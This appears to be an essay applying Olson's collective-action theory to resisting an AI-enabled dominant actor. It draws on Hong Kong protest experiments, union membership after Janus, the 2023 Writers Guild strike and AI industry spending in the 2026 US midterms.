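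They also cited a 1969 study of American campuses, in which the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations and other disturbances. This is good evidence that large groups produce some collective action, but weaker evidence that they produce enough to succeed, since fifty protesters can hold a demonstration at a university of thirty thousand without getting what they want.

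Oliver and Marwell disagreed with Olson less than their title suggests. They accepted that if everyone's interest and resources are equally small, as with a million people who have $1,000 each, collective action will generally not happen, whatever the group's size. Large contributors also have to find one another when none of them can pay alone. In a big city, five people who would each give $1 million to a museum may never meet. But the very rich tend to know each other, and the companies that own large data centres certainly do.

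### Which AI holders could pay

A few cloud companies, AI laboratories and governments control clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips, while most citizens and ordinary firms own none and rent access to a model. The model may obey them while they have access, but the supplier can raise the price or cut them off. If the supplier is the dominant actor, or sides with him, they could lose access just when they need it.

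The large owners will pay for everyone's defence only if they have an interest in it as well as the means. Computing power indicates what an owner could do, but Olson's *F* depends on what he would lose. Under a dominant actor, a cloud company might lose most of its business, or it might become that actor's best-paid supplier. A government would lose its authority and can raise taxes, so it is a better candidate to pay alone. A small country with few chips may care as much about AI dominance as Lithuania does about Russia, but it will need partners with more computing power.

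Whether the large holders form a privileged group, in which one member will pay for everyone, depends on what the defence costs. If a programme to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties costs $50 million, any of the nine firms would gain by funding it alone. If the only adequate defence is a rival AI system costing $500 million, no firm will build it alone. Five firms could pay $100 million each and still gain, but each would prefer to be one of the four that pay nothing. The nine would then be an intermediate group, small enough for members to notice who hasn't paid, but unable to fund the defence without an agreement. Anthropic's funding of a political network suggests that one company will sometimes pay for rules that would cover its rivals too.

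NATO's pipelines offer a model for such an agreement. If a company promises to pay 10% of every joint audit, it gets $10 of auditing for each dollar it spends, so it has more reason to approve a larger programme. Nine companies can plausibly negotiate the percentages, but each may be tempted to understate how much it values the audits to get a smaller share, so the agreement could fail.

Private benefits can also lead large members to contribute, as they did in NATO. A cloud company can charge its customers for secure servers, but nobody can sell legal protection for whistleblowers. Large members may therefore pay generously for some defences and neglect others that matter just as much.

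Large holders become more important if AI makes effort easy to scale up. Suppose the nine firms together have the same $1 billion at stake as the dominant actor. Under Esteban and Ray's formula, their odds of winning are about 1 to 6 when the cost elasticity, α, is 1.1, compared with 1 to 81,000 for the million people. At α = 3 the million do better than the nine, with odds of 100 to 1 compared with 2 to 1.

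### A rival who wants to rule

These calculations assume that the large holders want to prevent dominance. A company or government strong enough to stop the dominant actor may prefer to take its place, like Olson's shareholder who wants the manager's job.

Suppose the nine firms each want to rule, with as much at stake as the original dominant actor and the same costs. In a contest of the kind that Esteban and Ray describe, all ten spend the same amount and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. The rivals' spending makes the original actor unlikely to win, but the million people are no safer from domination, because one of the ten is certain to rule.

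That contest has to end with a winner, but real rivalries can go on for a very long time. Each would-be ruler loses if another succeeds, so each has a selfish reason to hold back whoever is ahead. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that allies who distrust one another keep larger forces in case they have to fight each other, so a quarrelsome alliance may coordinate badly and still be better armed. They also noted that a country loses when a friendly neighbour falls, because the enemy gains the neighbour's strength. For the same reason, a large AI company might defend small firms it cares nothing about, to stop a competitor from absorbing them.

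This is a good reply as long as the others can still stop the leader by acting together and expect to gain more from stopping him than from joining him. A laboratory whose AI improved faster than all its rivals' AIs combined would end the balance, whatever the rivals' motives. Small holders could help preserve it by buying from weaker suppliers, but few will accept a worse product for a benefit that everyone shares.

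The large holders might also stop competing. If ten companies agreed to divide the world's customers among themselves, there would be no single ruler, but the million people would have little power against them. By Olson's reasoning, ten companies could organise such an agreement much more easily than a million people could resist it.

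## Free riding among protesters in Hong Kong

If the large AI holders stay out of the fight or join the dominant actor, everyone else will have to resist without them. In *The paradox of revolution*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1971) applied Olson's reasoning to uprisings and doubted that ordinary people would resist even a government they hated. A better government is a collective good, so one person has little to gain by fighting for it and risks prison or death. Tullock concluded that people join a revolution, or help to put it down, mainly because of what they personally stand to gain or lose.

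The economics website Econlib gives a job in the new government as an example of such a gain. Tullock pointed out that revolutionaries often include members of the government they are overthrowing, who are well placed to fill the vacant posts. The prospect of a government job explains why officials change sides better than it explains why large crowds protest, since no government has jobs for all the protesters.

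Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, objects that Tullock overlooked unintended revolutions, which can grow out of individual acts that require very little sacrifice. But he agrees with Tullock that one cannot infer the chance of a successful uprising from how badly a population suffers. If they are right, the AI holders cannot count on the dominant actor's cruelty to provoke resistance.

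### Staying home because others will go

Economists call people's actions *strategic substitutes* if each person does less when he expects others to do more, and *strategic complements* if he does more. A free rider stays home when he expects many others to march, so free riding suggests that protesters' actions are substitutes. Most recent models of protest assume they are complements, on the grounds that a larger crowd is safer, more likely to succeed and more exciting to join.

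*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested which description fits Hong Kong. Each 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China in 1997, opponents of the Chinese Communist Party marched for democratic rights. About 500,000 people marched in 2003, and the government withdrew a bill against subversion.

A week before the 2016 march, the researchers emailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They asked the students whether they planned to march, what share of the other survey participants they thought planned to, and what share would actually go. A guess within two percentage points of the truth could earn HK$10, a little over US$1. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who had lived in Hong Kong since before secondary school and answered all three rounds of questions.

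About 17% of the students said they would march or probably would. On average, students had guessed 15.8%, but individual guesses varied widely. The day before the march, the researchers gave the true figure to a random two-thirds of the students and then asked everyone again how many would attend. Among students who received the figure, those who had guessed too low raised their forecasts by about 4.5 percentage points and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5, relative to students who did not receive it.

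Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked who had gone. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of students:

| Earlier guess of how many planned to march | Attended, without the true figure | Attended, with the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learnt that more of the others planned to, and more likely when they learnt that fewer did. Each extra percentage point of expected attendance lowered a student's chance of going by about half a percentage point. The researchers warn against taking this estimate too literally, because the information also changed how large a crowd students expected from the rest of Hong Kong.

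The effect was substantial for a single sentence of information. Among students who had guessed too high, the sentence brought out about 6% of those who would otherwise have stayed home. In earlier research on elections, letters urging people to vote persuaded about 1%, and home visits persuaded about 16%.

However, only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. The drop among students who had guessed too low is just short of statistically significant by the usual standard. The rise among those who had guessed too high is much less likely to be due to chance, but the group it is compared with included only one marcher.

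Students might also have lied about attending, but the researchers found little sign that they hid their support for Hong Kong's independence. Support was about the same among students who were asked directly and those who could answer in a way that concealed their individual views. Support for political violence, however, was 17 points higher when students could conceal it. Attending a legal march was much less sensitive than supporting either.

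Telling students the true figure barely changed total attendance, which was 3.1% among those who were told and 2.7% among those who were not. It discouraged some students and encouraged others, so giving everyone an accurate forecast would not necessarily shrink a movement.

### How much of this was free riding

Free riding is the natural explanation. If a march needs a certain number of people to impress the government, and enough others are coming, a student can stay home and lose nothing. Olson's theory is slightly different, because in it a selfish member of a latent group stays home whatever he expects others to do. The 2016 march drew about 26,000 people, and it is hard to see how one more could have mattered.

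The students who responded to the figure may have been willing to help only if they thought the march needed them. In keeping with this, Cantoni and colleagues found that more altruistic and cooperative students were more likely to march, even among students with similar political views.

They also found evidence for two explanations closer to Tullock's. Students thought that a larger protest was more likely to win democratic institutions, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, so some may have stayed away from a big march out of fear. Others may have cared what their friends would think, since joining a small march is stronger proof of conviction than joining a huge one. The students who turned out after learning that fewer people were going had friends with more strongly antiauthoritarian views. The researchers call the evidence for all three explanations suggestive, so the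 experiment is better evidence of strategic substitutes than of free riding in particular.

In Shadmehr's model in *Protest Puzzles*, expecting more people to protest can make the same person more or less willing to join, depending on how many a protest needs. Suppose a protest succeeds if at least 11 of 101 citizens take part. Any one citizen makes the difference only if exactly ten of the other hundred come. The chance of this is about 2% if each of the others comes with a probability of 5%, 13% if the probability is 10%, and 0.3% if it is 20%. A higher expected turnout therefore makes a person's own presence more likely to matter until that probability reaches 10%, and less likely after that.

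Participants will therefore tend to leave protesting to one another when the goal is modest and needs few people, as in Hong Kong in 2016, and to encourage one another when the goal is to topple a strong regime. Shadmehr also shows that a weaker regime can sometimes be more likely to survive, because each opponent assumes the others can succeed without his help. A dominant actor might benefit in the same way from seeming easy to stop.

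The model also answers Tullock's claim that people will not risk much for a collective good. The citizen who is just willing to join is so unsure about the others that he considers every turnout, from none of them to all of them, equally likely. With *N* other citizens, he has a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of making the difference. If success is worth *b*₀ to him personally, and he values each other person's gain at *b*₁, the highest cost he will accept is

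*c* = (*b*₀ + *b*₁ × *N*) / (*N* + 1).

A selfish person with $1,000 at stake in a population of a million will again accept a cost of only a tenth of a cent to take part. If he also values each stranger's freedom at $10, he will accept a cost of about $10. This remains true in a much larger population, because the number of people he might help grows as fast as his chance of helping them shrinks. A little altruism can therefore bring many people to a safe march, but it will not make them risk their jobs.

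### Friends and the following year's march

For *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues returned to the same university in 2017 to find out whether people who march once will march again. They offered about 45% of the students, chosen at random, HK$350 (roughly US$45) to spend five minutes at the march gathering information about the size of the crowd. Although the payment was not for attendance itself, only students who attended could earn it, so it worked as a selective incentive.

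To make sure that any effect came from the march rather than the money, they offered another 20% a similar sum to estimate crowding at a metro station a week later. The rest received no offer. A total of 849 students gave complete answers.

In 2017, about 1% of the students who did not receive the march offer attended, and the offer raised attendance by about ten percentage points. In 2018, 2.5% of the students who had not received the offer marched. Those who had received it were about five points more likely to march, even though there was no payment that year.

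Whether the effect lasted depended on how many of a student's classmates had also received the offer. The researchers had divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and varied the share of each group that received it. In 2017 the offer raised attendance by about the same amount whatever that share was. In 2018 it still raised attendance only in groups where at least half the students had received it. The increase was about three percentage points where half had received it and about eight where three-quarters had.

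Students in the same groups who had not received the offer were no more likely to march in 2018, so having classmates who had marched was not enough. Recipients in these groups reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people. They were also more likely to carry out their plans. Where three-quarters of the group had received the offer, more than 40% of the recipients who planned to march in 2018 did so, the highest rate of any group.

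These students had also become more optimistic about other people's support for the movement. If they had reacted as students did in 2016, some would have stayed home as a result. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people can feel their own attendance is unnecessary when strangers attend, but that friends make going more enjoyable and easier to arrange.

This result qualifies Olson's contrast between small and large groups, because a large movement can consist of many small groups. The groups in the experiment typically had between 10 and 20 participants, few enough for people to notice who came. Noam Yuchtman, a coauthor of the study, told the American Economic Association that social media might help sustain such groups, though the experiment did not test this. AI delegates might similarly help by finding compatible people and arranging for them to meet.

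But someone still has to bring the friends together the first time. In this case the researchers paid for that, for their own reasons. A movement would have to raise the money from its supporters, each of whom has the usual reasons to let the others pay. The exception is a movement that already has a lasting organisation, such as a union, that can collect dues.

### When a large turnout attracts people

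In Germany, forecasts of a large turnout discouraged protesters on the right and encouraged those on the left. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, by Hager, Hensel and colleagues, studied rallies by the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland and the left-wing protests against them, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. A week beforehand, the researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 likely protesters, who had attended an average of five earlier protests. They randomly showed each person a high or low expert forecast of turnout for their own side, and did the same for the opposing side.

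Right-wing supporters who saw a high forecast for their own side were 0.15 standard deviations less willing to protest, while left-wing supporters who saw one were 0.17 more willing. Both effects are small, since a standard deviation is roughly the typical spread in people's answers. The results are mostly about intentions, but the researchers also asked people in Berlin to send photographs of themselves at the protest, and these confirmed the result for the left.

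Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social motives. Left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement and enjoyed its protests more, and most of the public approved of their cause. They could expect a larger left-wing protest to be more enjoyable and bring them more praise, while right-wing supporters could expect more people to condemn them as their own protest grew. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not assign ties, enjoyment or public approval at random, so the two sides may have differed for other reasons.

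The same researchers also ran an experiment with volunteers who canvassed for a large European political party. Volunteers canvassed less when they learnt that more of their colleagues planned to canvass than they had thought. Canvassing is more like work than a social event, so it makes sense that people were more willing to leave it to others.

AI delegates that forecast turnout accurately could therefore help one protest and hurt another. If the dominant actor is popular at first, as the supplier of a very useful product might be, his early opponents may be in the position of the German right, with a small movement that most people disapprove of. They also cannot assume that more people will resist as he grows stronger, since neither side in Germany responded to forecasts that more of its opponents would turn out.

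### Protest under surveillance

In several years, hundreds of thousands of people marched in Hong Kong. Tullock's theory can explain this turnout only if friendship, enjoyment and a sense of identity count as private rewards. Cantoni and colleagues asked 59 people why they had joined the 2017 march. Twenty-seven said being politically active was an important part of their identity, and 28 said they believed the march would produce political change. Many protesters therefore do not share Tullock's view that their actions are futile.

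Those marches were legal, however, and the two that the researchers paid for or followed up, in 2017 and 2018, were peaceful. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and a dominant AI actor might tolerate even less protest. Cantoni and colleagues expect strategic complements to be more common where all protest is illegal. If a crackdown is certain, a larger crowd doesn't make it more likely but does spread the risk over more people. Opponents would then have less reason to free ride but more reason to wait for others to go first.

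Threats against leaders may also be enough to keep many people away. On the morning of the 2016 march, a bookseller whom mainland authorities had detained withdrew from leading it because he feared for his safety. The organisers had expected 100,000 people, about four times as many as came. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that his withdrawal may explain the shortfall, though they could not test this.

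AI surveillance could extend such threats to everyone in the crowd. Suppose a punishment, such as losing a job, costs a protester $5,000. If the police can arrest only 1,000 of a million marchers, chosen at random, the average cost per marcher is $5. In Shadmehr's model, someone who values each stranger's freedom at $10 would still march. If cameras and phone records identify half the marchers, and the dominant actor can dismiss them all or freeze their accounts, the average cost rises to $2,500. The same person would then march only if friendship and enjoyment were worth nearly that much to them.

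That cost also stays at $2,500 however many people come. The dominant actor would lose something by punishing half a million people, but less if AI could do their work. He might not have to punish so many, since he could use the same records to find people who regularly march together and concentrate on breaking up those groups.

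## How unions hold large groups together

Union members give up more than people who join a march. They pay dues every month and may go without wages for as long as a strike lasts. The higher pay a union wins usually goes to everyone in the workplace, so each worker would do best to let the others bear the cost. Large unions have still lasted for generations. Olson thought this was mainly because workers had little choice about joining.

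### Compulsion, insurance and small branches

In a closed shop, the employer hires only union members. In a union shop, new employees must join soon after they start. When Olson wrote, about 95% of unionised American workers had such arrangements, which made staying out very difficult. He pointed out that American union membership rose from 447,000 to about 2.1 million between 1897 and 1904, as strikes for union recognition became much more common. He admitted that this timing was only suggestive, since a growing union is also better able to win a closed shop.

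Olson's better evidence comes from votes. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required a secret ballot before a workplace could have a union shop, and its sponsors apparently expected workers to reject the arrangement. Over the next four years, unions won 97% of the ballots. Yet such workers seldom took part in union life. In one study he cites, fewer than 5% of members often attended branch meetings.

A worker can want everyone to pay dues and still prefer not to pay them himself, just as a voter can support a tax and then claim every deduction. Olson saw no contradiction in this. In one district of the machinists' union, attendance at meetings dropped sharply after the union stopped fining members who missed them. Only 29% of the members were satisfied with the attendance, though any of them could have improved it by going.

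Some unions also offered members benefits they could not easily get elsewhere. Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851, paid sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. American railway unions offered accident insurance when many insurers would not sell it to railway workers. Government insurance schemes and commercial insurers later took away much of this advantage. Unions also help members with complaints against managers, but American law came to require them to represent non-members fairly too. Olson suspected that a non-member's complaint would still get less attention.

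Small branches also helped unions hold together. The earliest unions appeared among printers, shoemakers and building workers rather than in the big factories. In a small workplace, people know who kept working during a strike and can shun him. A national union can then hold its branches together with strike funds and expert advice that they would lose by leaving. Olson called this a federal group, and it was the main case in which he expected social pressure to get a large number of people to act. By 1965 he thought it was becoming less important, because many branches had more than a thousand members. Hong Kong students kept marching when enough of their classmates had marched before, which suggests that a large movement can still gain a lot from small groups.

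### Paying for politics with something else

A union can also use dues from a closed shop to fund a lobby as a by-product, which is why Olson called his account of large lobbies the *by-product theory*. In a democracy, a purely political association cannot legally force anyone to join, and it offers members nothing that non-members would miss. Most early American unions that concentrated on political reform failed, while those that bargained with employers survived and only later became a political force.

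Olson's comparison of doctors and professors shows how much the private service may matter. The American Medical Association published the journal that most doctors relied on. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received it, while fewer than 30% read any medical literature besides it and their state society's journal. Professors got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, so the American Association of University Professors had much less to offer. Olson thought the professors' association could rival the doctors' lobby if it took over the journals. That is hard to verify, because medical societies also influenced hospital appointments, and professors' associations had no such power over careers.

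A lobby whose members join for benefits such as insurance does not have to please them politically. Olson recognised that such members will probably keep paying even if they dislike how the leaders spend the surplus. An association of AI holders could therefore keep a million satisfied customers while its leaders reached an agreement with the dominant actor.

### Who builds the first organisation

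Critics object that selective incentives explain how an organisation survives but not how it begins. Before a union can enforce a closed shop, someone has to build it, and the whole workforce benefits from that work. Olson conceded that compulsory membership could not account for the first unions, and answered that they were small. A dozen printers can organise without forcing anyone to join, make membership compulsory once they are strong enough, and later join forces with printers elsewhere.

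Other writers put more weight on founders, whom they called political entrepreneurs. A founder may organize a group because he wants a salary, a political career or the pleasure of being in charge. Olson welcomed the idea in a 1971 appendix. He thought a trusted leader could help a small group agree on how to share the costs, but that people in a large group would ignore an appeal for voluntary contributions. There, the founder would have to invent a selective incentive, such as a service that people will pay for.

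A patron can also help an organisation start, either by paying some of its early expenses or by making it easier to get established. The United States government made it easier for unions with the Wagner Act of 1935. Before the Act, a union generally needed enough support to win recognition through a strike. Under the Act, it needed only to win a majority vote, and the employer then had to bargain with it. Union membership grew by 55% in 1937, the year the Supreme Court upheld the law. A friendly government could give AI holders similar help, for example by requiring AI suppliers to negotiate with an elected association of their customers. It would have to do so before the dominant actor gained control of the government.

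### What happened when public employees could stop paying

Until June 2018, public employees in many states who refused to join the union at their workplace still had to pay it a "fair share" fee, usually about 70% to 80% of full dues, according to Reason. The United States Supreme Court ended this form of compulsion in *Janus v. AFSCME*. If dues were $800 a year and the fee was $600, an employee saved only $200 by staying out of the union before the ruling. Afterwards he saved the full $800 and kept the benefits of the union's contract.

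Olson had predicted that if workers followed the same profit motive as businessmen, enforcing laws that let them refuse to pay would kill the unions. Other forecasts were milder. A union-backed think tank expected 726,000 workers to stop paying, according to Reason's *Unions Could Lose 726,000 Members if Mark Janus Wins*. This implied that membership would eventually fall by about 15%. AFSCME, the union of state, county and municipal employees and the defendant in the case, said union analysts had feared a loss of more than 30%, according to The Washington Times (2019). The National Education Association (NEA), the largest teachers' union, planned for the equivalent of 2.11 million full-time members by 2019–20 but later budgeted for 2.29 million, according to Education Week (2019).

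The table compares figures from before and after the ruling. SEIU is the Service Employees International Union, which has many members in government jobs.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fee payers, AFSCME | 112,233 (2017) | 2,215 (2018) |
| Fee payers, SEIU | 104,501 (2017) | about 6,000 (2018) |
| Workers AFSCME said it represented | 1.41 million (2018 filing) | 1.33 million (2019 filing) |
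| NEA, full-time equivalents | 2.45 million, including fee payers (2017–18) | 2.29 million (2019–20 budget) |
| Public-sector union members, whole country | 7.2 million, or 34.4% (2017) | 7.3 million, or 32.9% (2025) |
| Membership rate in local government | 40.1% (2017) | 37.8% (2025) |

The people who had been paying only because they had to stopped almost at once. The NEA had nearly 88,000 fee payers before the ruling, and the American Federation of Teachers lost 84,600, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mass Exodus of Public Union Fee Payers After High Court Ruling*. Together the four unions lost about 380,000. Olson's theory predicts this, although some of these people may have disliked their union's politics and would have refused to pay even if their own money had made a difference.

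Existing members are a better test, because they had chosen to join. *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus* (Bagchi, 2026) uses membership records from 17 state governments and 376 local ones in the affected states. The number of dues-paying members fell by about 9% in the first year and 15% over three years, so most members kept paying for union representation they could have had free. The three-year figure has a plausible range of roughly 8% to 22%, but it is close to the forecast from the think tank with union backing.

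State governments lost about 22% of their union members over the three years, and local governments about 10%. Losses were smaller among teachers, police officers and firefighters, which Bagchi attributes to a stronger attachment to their unions. Many of them work in schools and stations where colleagues know one another well, so Olson's small branches may be part of the explanation. The average government in the sample lost only 9%, so governments with more union members tended to lose a larger percentage. That also fits Olson's theory, but large governments differ from small ones in many ways besides size.

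Bagchi found no noticeable effect on wages through 2021, when the data end. Workers who left their union therefore seem to have saved their dues without losing pay. If unions can maintain wages with fewer people paying dues, more members may leave.

Surveys of workers suggest a much smaller decline than the membership records. An article published by the American Bar Association reports that membership among state employees rose from 28.6% to 29.4% in the first year, when Bagchi's records show a sharp fall. DiSalvo (2022), in *By the Numbers*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, found larger losses in employers' records from Washington and Oregon than elsewhere, and suggested that workers and unions may overstate membership. The Mackinac Center, which campaigns for workers' right to leave, counts nearly 550,000 fewer people paying the three largest public-sector unions, a drop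 of more than 10%. Although the center has an interest in finding a large decline, its percentage is lower than Bagchi's.

The latest national figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), lack data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown. They are a poor measure of the ruling's effect because they include federal employees, who never had to pay compulsory fees, and workers in states that already banned such fees. Union density among federal employees rose from 29.9% to 31.1% in 2025, according to EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025*. Across the whole economy, unions represented 16.5 million workers, of whom 1.8 million, about 11%, were not members. That share is surprisingly small, given that many of the members could have stopped paying too.

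Olson was therefore right that people would leave once they could benefit without paying, but wrong to expect the unions to collapse, at least within eight years. Habit, loyalty, the trouble of resigning and services such as legal help probably kept many members in. These would be little help to a new association of AI holders at the start, since it would have no members to keep. Unions have also had to make up for lost revenue, and DiSalvo found that some did so by raising dues. A union that loses 15% of its payers has to charge the rest about 18% more to collect the same amount, which gives them another reason to leave.

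### Writers on strike over AI

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, combined several of the methods Olson described in a strike that was partly about AI. About 11,500 writers were on strike for 148 days from 2 May 2023. Nearly 98% of those who voted had authorised the strike, much as workers in the 1940s had voted to make themselves pay dues.

The Guild's contract gives writers minimum rates, payments when studios reuse their work, and employer contributions to health insurance and pensions. Writers earn these only on jobs for companies that have signed the contract, so they have good reason to stay within the system. But these benefits did little to keep writers on strike, because they depended on the work writers were refusing to do. The Guild offered hardship loans to help members hold out.

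Penalties probably mattered more. The Guild could fine, suspend or expel a member who wrote for a struck company. It could not fine non-members, but it could bar them from ever joining, a serious threat to anyone starting a career because the major studios hire under the Guild's contract. Members could legally give up full membership, keep paying part of their dues and work through the strike, but the Guild would not take them back. Television writers also tend to work in small teams and depend on one another for their next job, so the Guild is much closer to Olson's federation of small groups than a million AI users would be.

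The contract that ended the strike does not let studios count AI as a writer. AI-generated text cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay, even if the studio gives it to the writer to rewrite. Studios must tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated, and they cannot make writers use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, though the Guild reserved the right to object.

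These terms protected every writer who worked under the contract, including those who never picketed. They also protected the Guild's ability to strike again, since a studio that could replace its writers with AI would have less to fear from a walkout. But the contract ran only until 1 May 2026, so the Guild had to negotiate again within three years. A dominant actor who did not need the AI holders' labour would be harder to bring into negotiations at all.

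### Bargaining by people who produce information

AI companies still need information. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that the people who produce this information sell it together. Journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would hand the rights to their material to trusted intermediaries, who would negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and what the companies may do with the resulting systems.

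Vincent and colleagues argue that in a competitive market, the price of information falls towards the cost of copying it, which is close to zero, so most of the profit goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. AI makes this worse by extracting more value from anything public, and in the extreme case power ends up with a few actors or even one. They argue that making all information public would not prevent this, because the richest actors could use it best.

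Such a body would have a built-in selective incentive, because it could pay licence fees only to members. Suppose it collected $200 a year for each of a million members and kept $20 of each $200 for political work. It would have $20 million a year for that work, and a member who left would lose $180 a year. This is Olson's by-product theory applied to data, though Vincent and colleagues do not present it that way.

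The body would first have to persuade AI companies to pay, which is harder than it was for the Guild to persuade studios. Studios need writers for new scripts, but an AI company may already have copied a journalist's old articles. It can also turn to people outside the pool, who may sell for less. Vincent and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty and urge producers to publish in ways that keep AI companies from taking their material without negotiating. If courts decide that copyright law permits training without a licence, keeping material private may be many producers' only leverage.

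Vincent and colleagues consider the law perhaps the most basic obstacle. Competitors who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law. American labour law generally protects employees who bargain together through a union, but freelance writers and website owners often count as independent businesses. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators to issue guidance or create "safe harbours", rules stating which joint ventures are legal. They also suggest that American states could help through Parker immunity, a doctrine that shields some conduct from federal antitrust law when a state authorises and supervises it. They admit in a footnote that collective action by labour could itself produce unhealthy cartels.

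Even with legal protection, the plan has a weakness as a defence against domination, because its income comes from selling AI companies data that improve their systems. If one of those companies is the dominant actor, the pool earns money by making that actor more capable. Vincent and colleagues expect the intermediaries to care about more than money and to restrict how companies use the data. That depends on leaders who will turn down a good offer and on a way to check what a company does with the data once it has them.

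### What an association of AI holders could offer

An AI company can tie its staff to it with shares. An association of AI holders would need another benefit that it can withhold from people who don't pay.

Computing power is easy to withhold, because the association can close an account. Doing so wastes little, since a chip that is busy with one person's work is not available for another's anyway, although holders without access would be less able to help in an emergency. Competition is the greater difficulty, because the association has to add the cost of the common defence to its price. A dominant actor who can supply computing power just as cheaply could undercut the association, take its customers and still make a profit. Members would have a stronger reason to stay if the association owned a data centre and guaranteed them access in a shortage, but someone would have to pay for the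 data centre first.

Security fixes are a much worse benefit to reserve for members. An association can license a fix only to members, or give it to them a month early, but copies will spread. Withholding fixes also weakens the common defence, because an attacker can take over an unprotected computer and use it against a protected one. The attacker may also learn about the flaw by studying the fix. It makes more sense to give fixes to everyone and charge for related services, such as installing them, watching for intrusions and sending experts after an attack. These services take people's time or computing power, so the association can limit them to members without leaving a known hole in everyone else's software.

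An insurer can refuse to pay people who have no policy without making anyone else easier to attack. It can also require its customers to take precautions, which helps their neighbours. Insurance for people whom the dominant actor punishes would be especially useful, because people would lose less by resisting him. In the earlier example of a million marchers, a premium of $5 would cover the losses if he could punish only 1,000 of them. If he could punish half, the premium would have to be $2,500, and the scheme would collapse. Surveillance that let him punish that many people would therefore make protest uninsurable as well as dangerous. No policy could cover the dominant actor's final victory, since everyone would claim at once and he would control the courts.

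Legal defence is partly a benefit for members and partly one for everyone. An association can limit its lawyers to members' cases, and the doctors who joined for help with malpractice suits show that this attracts members. But a court's ruling can affect non-members too. If the association defends only its own members, the dominant actor can first sue someone who cannot afford a good lawyer, win, and use the precedent against everyone else. The association would do better to reserve routine help for members but also defend non-members in cases that could set an important precedent. That gives people slightly less reason to join, as American unions found when the law made them represent non-members too.

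AI could make all these schemes cheaper to run, but it would do the same for competitors who spend nothing on the common defence.

A compulsory levy would remove the need to compete. AI holders could vote to add $100 to every subscription, as workers once voted for the union shop, and many who would never pay voluntarily might vote for it. Workers could rely on employers to enforce the union shop because the union could strike and the law recognised the agreement. AI suppliers would have no such reason to collect a levy for their customers' association, especially if the dominant actor were itself a supplier, so a government would have to make them do it.

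## AI companies' money in the 2026 United States elections

If a government wanted AI suppliers to collect a levy for their customers' common defence, it would have to overcome the suppliers' lobbying. By Olson's reasoning, a few companies with a lot at stake should do well against a much larger public in such contests. The November 2026 US midterm elections tested this prediction. A handful of AI investors and executives spent heavily to elect a Congress that would regulate AI lightly, while polls showed that most Americans wanted more regulation.

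Lobbying differs from a seizure of power in that voters could ignore the advertisements the donors paid for, and some of the donors' candidates lost. The elections can show how concentrated interests fare against dispersed ones in ordinary politics, but not how people would resist an actor who could cancel elections.

### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC that started in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Leading the Future's main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has billions of dollars in AI companies, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. They want a single set of national AI rules that would be lighter than many state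 laws and override them. The network's Think Big arm spends on Democrats, and its American Mission arm spends on Republicans.

The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish its critics in Congress and reward its friends in both parties. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Federal filings showed much less, just over $75 million in June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife together gave about $25 million. These three households supplied about $75 million, which a hundred million people could have matched by giving 75 cents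 each.

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its leaders are two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. They want stricter safeguards and oppose federal attempts to block state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. Scripps News reports that the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million.

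Anthropic gave its money on the condthat the nonprofit not spend it on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for the Intercept. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the permitted use as policy education. The condition keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of campaign advertisements, but the gifts may still help candidates indirectly, because an organisation that receives $10 million for policy education can move $10 million of its other money from education to elections.

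The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, and Anthropic's donation is public only because Anthropic announced it. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Carson says employees of several other AI companies also gave. The two networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests, according to the same article. Both accept some rules, such as protection for children online, and they mainly disagree about when federal law should override state law.

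### What the public wanted

In a Pew survey that the Los Angeles Times cites, 58% of American adults feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of respondents opposed the construction of AI data centres near them, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

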